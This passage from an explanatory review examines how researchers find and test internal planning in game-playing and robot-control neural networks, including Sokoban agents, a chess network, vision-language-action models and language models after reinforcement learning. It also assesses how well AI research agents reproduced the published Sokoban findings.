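The detailed explanation of how a Sokoban agent plans comes from a single network. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start produces different weights, which could solve the same levels in another way. An explanation that held for only one training run would be of little use for studying other agents.

### Four more Sokoban networks

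Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained with different seeds. Inspecting 96 channels by hand in each network would have been slow, so they labeled the channels automatically. For every channel, they measured how well its activations predict future box and agent moves in each direction, trying different shifts and both signs. A channel received a label if its AUC exceeded 0.95. A channel counted as long-term if it predicted moves 50 steps away better than the next move, and as short-term if the reverse was true.

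| Network | Box | Agent | Long-term | Short-term | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 | 7 |
| New seed 1 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 | 6 |
| New seed 2 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 8 |
| New seed 3 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 | 7 |
| New seed 4 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 | 6 |

The long-term and short-term columns count the box and agent channels a second time, sorted by how far ahead they predict.

Taufeeque and colleagues mark the first row as manual, but it doesn't match their hand labels, which include 20 box channels and 10 agent channels. The row is probably the output of the automatic method. It has seven next-action channels, the same number that the automatic method found out of the eight the researchers had identified by hand.

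On the original network, the automatic box and agent labels matched the hand labels with an F1 of only 73.7%. With 38 automatic labels and 30 hand labels, this implies that about 25 were shared, so the automatic method added about 13 channels and missed about 5. Some of the additions may be reasonable, since a few channels in the hand-labeled combined group, such as L1H2, seem to track only one direction.

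Errors of this size make the counts in the table unreliable, and the true numbers of box channels in the new networks could be quite different from the 21 to 28 counted. The error rate may also be higher in the new networks, where there are no hand labels to compare with. The method can find only the kinds of channel that the researchers had already found in the first network. If a new network had a channel that represents which box to push next, the method would leave it unlabeled.

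The kernels are better evidence that the networks work alike. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the kernels between box channels of the same direction, and in every network the weights were high in the direction of the path and near zero elsewhere. The labels come from activations and the kernels from weights, so the labeling doesn't guarantee this pattern, and wrong labels should make it less distinct rather than create it.

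The evidence for competition between directions is less consistent. The main text reports this mechanism in all four new networks, but the appendix reports it in "most networks". The appendix also counts a connection between directions as evidence of competition if it is merely weaker than a direction's connection to itself. A weak positive connection doesn't suppress the other direction, so at least one network may choose between routes in another way.

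Taufeeque and colleagues report no ablations or steering on the new networks. Their results show that similar parts develop in each training run, but not that the parts matter equally in each. Repeating the memory ablation would be an easy way to check. If clearing the path channels again did far more damage than clearing the others, that would also show that the automatic labels are good enough for this purpose.

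### Other architectures on the same puzzle

Bush and colleagues varied the architecture, training one agent with a single layer that ran nine times per move and another, the nine-layer agent mentioned earlier, that ran each layer once. After 100 million training steps, the single-layer agent solved 84.9% of unseen levels and the nine-layer agent solved 94.2%. Linear probes decoded planned moves from both agents, though in the nine-layer agent they worked well only in layers 6 to 9. With five thinking steps, the nine-layer agent solved 5.3% more of the medium-difficulty levels, but the single-layer agent solved only 0.8% more. On a set of 1,000 levels, a 0.8% gain would be eight levels, which is weak evidence that the single-layer agent benefits from extra time at all.

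Their ResNet departs further from the original design. It is a feedforward network of 24 blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, and it must compute its plan from scratch at every observation. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a different ResNet, which solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, close to the 99.3% their DRC(3,3) network solved. The gap was much wider on hard levels, where the ResNet solved 26.2% and the DRC(3,3) network solved 42.8%.

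In the ResNet of Bush and colleagues, the plan seems to develop from block to block instead of from tick to tick. Single-square probes for box pushes improved until about layer 10 and then got worse, while those for the agent's path improved until about layer 16. This suggests that the network plans the boxes' routes first and then the agent's path. The 10×10 DRC network works in much the same order, since its agent-movement channels copy the box routes. The ResNet had a complete and correct plan by layer 10 in two of the four levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate.

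Bush and colleagues had to multiply the probe vectors by four to steer the ResNet. This factor is hard to interpret on its own, because the ResNet's activations may be larger than those of their main agent. The nine-layer DRC agent needed the same factor, so the problem isn't specific to ResNets. An edit's size relative to the normal spread of activations at that layer would be more informative.

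The edits worked very well in the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate in later ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that the ResNet forms its initial plan there and then refines it. But first-layer activations contain little information beyond the board itself, so the probe's vector for NEVER may partly represent "wall". Adding it along the short route could then make the agent take the long one by making the short route look blocked, rather than by editing a plan directly. Applying a probe for walls to the edited activations would test this.

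### A different game

Mini PacMan is a grid game, like Sokoban, in which the agent moves through a 13×13 maze and eats the food that covers every open square. Ghosts chase the agent, but after eating a power pill it can eat them for 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on this game and, as they had in Sokoban, probed for the direction from which the agent would next enter each square. They found little evidence that the network represents this direction.

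That failure is not surprising, because the agent has to visit nearly every square to finish a level, and how it enters a distant square depends on where the ghosts go before then. After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues found that probes could decode which squares the agent would use within the next 16 steps. Probes that also had to predict directions worked much better when they read a 3×3 patch than when they read a single square. The network may therefore spread directions over neighboring squares, or it may represent only which squares the agent will visit.

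In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded path often leads to a pill or an edible ghost, whatever the distance, whereas the Sokoban agent seems to plan to the end of the level. If the Mini PacMan agent does plan from one target to the next, a 16-step window only approximates what it represents, which would explain the relatively low probe scores. However, an agent that always went to the nearest pill would also have a predictable path. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary and report no steering experiments, so the results support only the claim that the path can be decoded.

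The Sokoban methods thus need a new guess about the plan's form for each game. For the block-breaking game Breakout, Bush and colleagues suggest probing for the bricks that the agent will remove over its next ten hits. The guess can also be wrong about what individual channels represent, as in the Heist network, where the same channels respond to several targets. For a network with no spatial layout, Bush and colleagues suggest probing a whole layer at once, but such a probe has many more weights and so can more easily fit accidental patterns.

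### A chess network that learned from search

The best-known evidence of look-ahead in a larger game-playing network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied its policy network without the search procedure that normally accompanies it. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It processes each of the 64 squares as a separate unit, so researchers can examine what it computes at a particular square, as they can in Sokoban.

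Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solves but a much weaker network does not. They altered each position slightly so that the best move changed, then patched activations from the altered position into the original run. Patching disrupted Leela's choice of move unusually strongly at certain squares of future moves, such as the square Leela would move to after the opponent's reply. They also found attention heads that move information between the squares of later and earlier moves. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

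The 92% applies to positions in which Leela identifies a single best line of play. In such puzzles the later moves are nearly forced, so the figure doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in quiet positions. The 2025 follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead depends heavily on the position. In some positions the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and there was evidence that it considers more than one line.

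Elias Sandmann and colleagues, also in 2025, read out a preferred move from each layer as if that layer were the last. The moves generally got stronger from layer to layer, but sometimes the solution to a puzzle appeared in a middle layer and a later layer replaced it with another move. An analyst who decoded only the final layer would miss these solutions.

Leela is a comparison case because its training was not model-free. Its developers had the program play games against itself using an explicit search, and trained the network to predict the moves that the search favored. The network therefore learned to imitate moves chosen by look-ahead, whereas the Sokoban agents learned from reward alone. The chess results show that a network can do some look-ahead in a single pass, but not that training on reward alone would have produced it.

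### Robot policies

The networks that now control many robots are far larger. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, one of the most studied, has 7 billion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the 10×10 Sokoban network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then fine-tune it to imitate recorded robot movements. OpenVLA and π0-FAST learned this way, and π0.5 also learned mainly from demonstrations. None of the three is a reinforcement learning agent in the sense of the maze and Sokoban networks.

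Reading and editing individual neurons still works to some extent. Häon and colleagues looked for neurons in OpenVLA that favor words about speed. In simulation, activating the "fast" neurons made the robot arm move 27.7% farther on average than activating the "slow" ones. The effect varied a lot with how many neurons were edited and how strongly. The link between these neurons and the word "fast" comes from pretraining on text and images, so finding them reveals little about what the model learned from the robot data.

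Steering with a sparse autoencoder can be quite precise. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named features by a fixed rule and kept a name only if it held on new episodes. They then fixed one named feature at a high value while OpenVLA controlled the robot. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features of the same strength did not steer the arm.

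Ahmed and colleagues also dispute an earlier finding by Swann and colleagues that fewer than one in 200 features in OpenVLA are general and the rest respond only to particular scenes or episodes. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions before training their autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues processed each position separately and found many features that generalized to new episodes. Averaging a Sokoban channel over the whole board would similarly destroy the information about which square a box will leave.

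The positions in a robot policy correspond to words, parts of the coming action, or patches of a camera image. One object may cover several patches or hide another. An analyst has no equivalent of a board square at which to check whether a predicted push took place. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead tied features to events in the robot's movement, such as the moment when the arm changes course to grasp something.

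Jin and colleagues also found that a good reconstruction can still ruin the policy. They replaced the activations in one layer with an autoencoder's copy and let the robot carry on:

| Policy and layer | Variance the copy preserves | Success without the copy | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |

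OpenVLA selects each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can change which value it selects, and these errors accumulate over an episode. Failed runs typically ended with the robot hardly moving. π0.5 produces continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better. Preserved variance alone is a misleading measure of the autoencoder's reliability, because it is highest where the autoencoder does the most damage.

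The places where edits worked also differed between the two models. Jin and colleagues could measurably lower OpenVLA's success by editing single features. In π0.5, the part that processes images and text barely responded to such edits, while the part that generates movements failed under almost any edit to its high-ranking features. The layer chosen in a published study is therefore a poor guide to where to intervene in a different architecture.

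### Language models after reinforcement learning

Many language models now also go through reinforcement learning, but only after learning from a vast amount of text. The analyst therefore first has to separate what reinforcement learning added from what the model had already learned.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked how features changed as they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. They fitted one sparse autoencoder to activations from the original model and all later checkpoints so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Separate autoencoders would have numbered their features arbitrarily. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers. Those that grew stronger were largely related to layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around formulas.

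Adding these features to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when the answer had to be correct and in the required format, compared with 17.5% for the model after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when format didn't count, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers in a way the grader could recognize. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The first result comes from a short training run on a small model and doesn't show that reinforcement learning only ever teaches formatting.

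Du and colleagues' method would also suit the Sokoban checkpoints, where researchers have so far tracked probe scores and one set of weights. It shows which features changed and how they affect the output, but it doesn't give the step-by-step mechanism that the Sokoban kernels provide.

Such mechanisms are much harder to find in large models. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain networks in full and toward safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools for monitoring, but the team doesn't yet trust them as a main line of defense. Even the far smaller Sokoban network has channels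 that nobody has been able to label.

### AI systems as analysts

If each new agent takes researchers months to analyze, automation may be the only way to study many of them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested how much of the Sokoban analysis AI systems could do on their own. They gave the systems a trained Sokoban agent and its environment, and asked whether such agents form internal plans and how those plans guide behavior. The systems had no web access and were not given the findings of Bush and colleagues.

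In Du and Chung's system, Station, six AI analysts built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 choose research directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. Du and Chung added a supervisor that holds each analyst to its chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, each analyst must review its work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. After 300 rounds, another AI system combines the results into a report.

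Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the published findings into 11 items. A language model then checked which items each report stated and supported with evidence. The table shows the average share recovered over three runs:

| System | Probing (4 items) | How plans form (4) | Interventions (3) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 99.1% | 63.9% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 52.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
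| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 41.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% |

The language model's grading seems reliable. One of the original paper's authors graded six of the reports without knowing which system had written them, and 64 of the 66 judgments matched the model's.

Du and Chung gave the other systems at least as much experiment time on average, but those systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for early on and never made up for it. Station wrote about twice as much text as Codex Multiagent-v2, but this doesn't explain the gap, because Station had already recovered 72.4% of the items after 100 rounds, when it had written about as much as Codex did in total. Without the supervisor and the reviews, Station's score fell to 57.9%, with a large drop in interventions. Station also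 combines models from three companies, so the comparison with the other systems can't isolate the effect of its decentralized organization.

Station's analysts never found that the agent plans forward from boxes and backward from targets. This is a serious omission, because bidirectional planning reveals more about the algorithm than any other part of the result. It also led to the plan-extension kernels. An analyst can train a probe by following a standard recipe, but to notice that routes grow from both ends, they have to watch the decoded routes develop on well-chosen levels.

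The score partly measures how closely a report followed the original methods. One item requires a probe that reads only a small area, another requires steering with the probe's own vectors, and a third requires levels with a short route and a long one. The path-channel analysis by Taufeeque and colleagues gives a deeper account of the planning mechanism, but it would fail at least the steering item because they edited channels directly. A system that found a better method could therefore score lower. Chung also coauthored the paper by Bush and colleagues, so it helps that the list of items was final before the runs and all the reports are public.

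The models may also have seen the 2025 paper in training, since their knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. Du and Chung concede that they can't rule this out, but argue that memory alone doesn't explain the result, because the other systems and direct prompting recovered few of the findings. The grading also required experimental evidence, which a model can't supply from memory. On two other topics, Station made discoveries that closely matched work published after the cutoffs.

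These arguments make pure recall unlikely, but memory could still have helped the analysts choose what to probe for, the step at which the other systems went wrong. They would not have needed the 2025 paper for this, because Taufeeque and colleagues had already published probes for future box and agent moves in the same kind of network in 2024. On the other hand, the 2025 paper's abstract mentions bidirectional search, so a model that remembered the paper well would probably have looked for it. A cleaner test would use a question with no published answer, such as how the 10×10 network decides when to switch between boxes.

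These systems are still weak at choosing such questions. One of the original authors rated 24 of the analysts' research proposals that went beyond the published findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The author's main complaint was that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about planning. For now, the systems seem better suited to repeating a known analysis on new networks. The four additional Sokoban networks would be a good start, because the ablations and edits are already well defined and nobody has reported running them on those networks.
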